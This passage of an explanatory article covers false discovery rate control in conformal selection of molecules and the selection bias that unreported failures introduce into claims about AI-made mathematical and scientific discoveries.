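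At a target of 20%, the FDR was 30.3% when the calibration molecules shared scaffolds with the training data. When they had new scaffolds, the FDR was statistically consistent with the target. The prediction model and the molecules under test were the same in both cases. The FDR probably exceeded the target in the first case because the model makes larger errors on new scaffolds, so more bad molecules get high predictions than the familiar calibration molecules would suggest. Calibrating on new scaffolds required measurements for 428 molecules, which a team entering a new area of chemistry may not have.

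Filtering out uncertain predictions didn't help. Srivastava and Kassetty found that 61.5% of the 124 molecules with the highest predictions were hits. The share fell to 59.1% when they first removed the 20% of molecules with the most uncertain predictions. Conformal selection also ranks molecules almost entirely by the prediction, so it mainly helps decide how many to send to the laboratory.

*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows that one version of conformal selection controls the FDR if inactive molecules are at least as common in the calibration set as in the new batch and their scores are distributed the same way in both. A calibration set of molecules that chemists had already picked as promising could fail the first condition, because it would contain a smaller share of inactive molecules than an unfiltered library.

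The solubility experiment in that paper, like the lipophilicity experiment and the earlier HIV example, used existing measurements. In a live project, the team would assay only the molecules the method selected. Adding those results to the calibration set would make it unrepresentative, so the team would also need to test a random sample of the molecules the method rejected.

### What the records leave out

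Most announcements of AI discoveries don't report how many problems the system tried. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026. In papers that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI, 510 of the 717 mentions of named open problems (71%) described the problem as fully resolved. An AI model assigned these labels from the papers' own descriptions, and the survey did not include an independent check of the proofs. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra resolved only 3% of the conjectures in the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*. Those conjectures were unusually hard, but the benchmark also counted every failure, whereas failed attempts rarely lead to a paper.

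A formal proof is valid however many attempts came before it, so the missing failures affect only estimates of cost and success rates. But whether anyone should believe a statistical finding depends on how many hypotheses the system tested. Fifty hypotheses with p-values below 0.05 could be strong evidence if it tested 60, but chance alone would produce about 50 if it tested 1,000 false ones.

Reviewers usually see only the candidates that survive. Mathematicians graded Aletheia's 212 answers but nothing from the other 488 problems, so nobody can tell from the record how many good answers its verifier missed. Sengupta and colleagues tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, about the design of web forms, in a live experiment that split visitors evenly between two designs. Sign-ups rose from 3,400 to 15,100. Because this was a fresh measurement, the winner's curse from the original search doesn't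 inflate it, but the result isn't evidence for the hypotheses that nobody tried in a live experiment.

An error rate from one batch may not apply to the next. A search solves the easiest problems first, so if Aletheia returned to the Erdős problems that were still open, it would probably find fewer good answers per attempt, and a larger share of the answers its verifier passed would be wrong. A newer model could lower the error rate.
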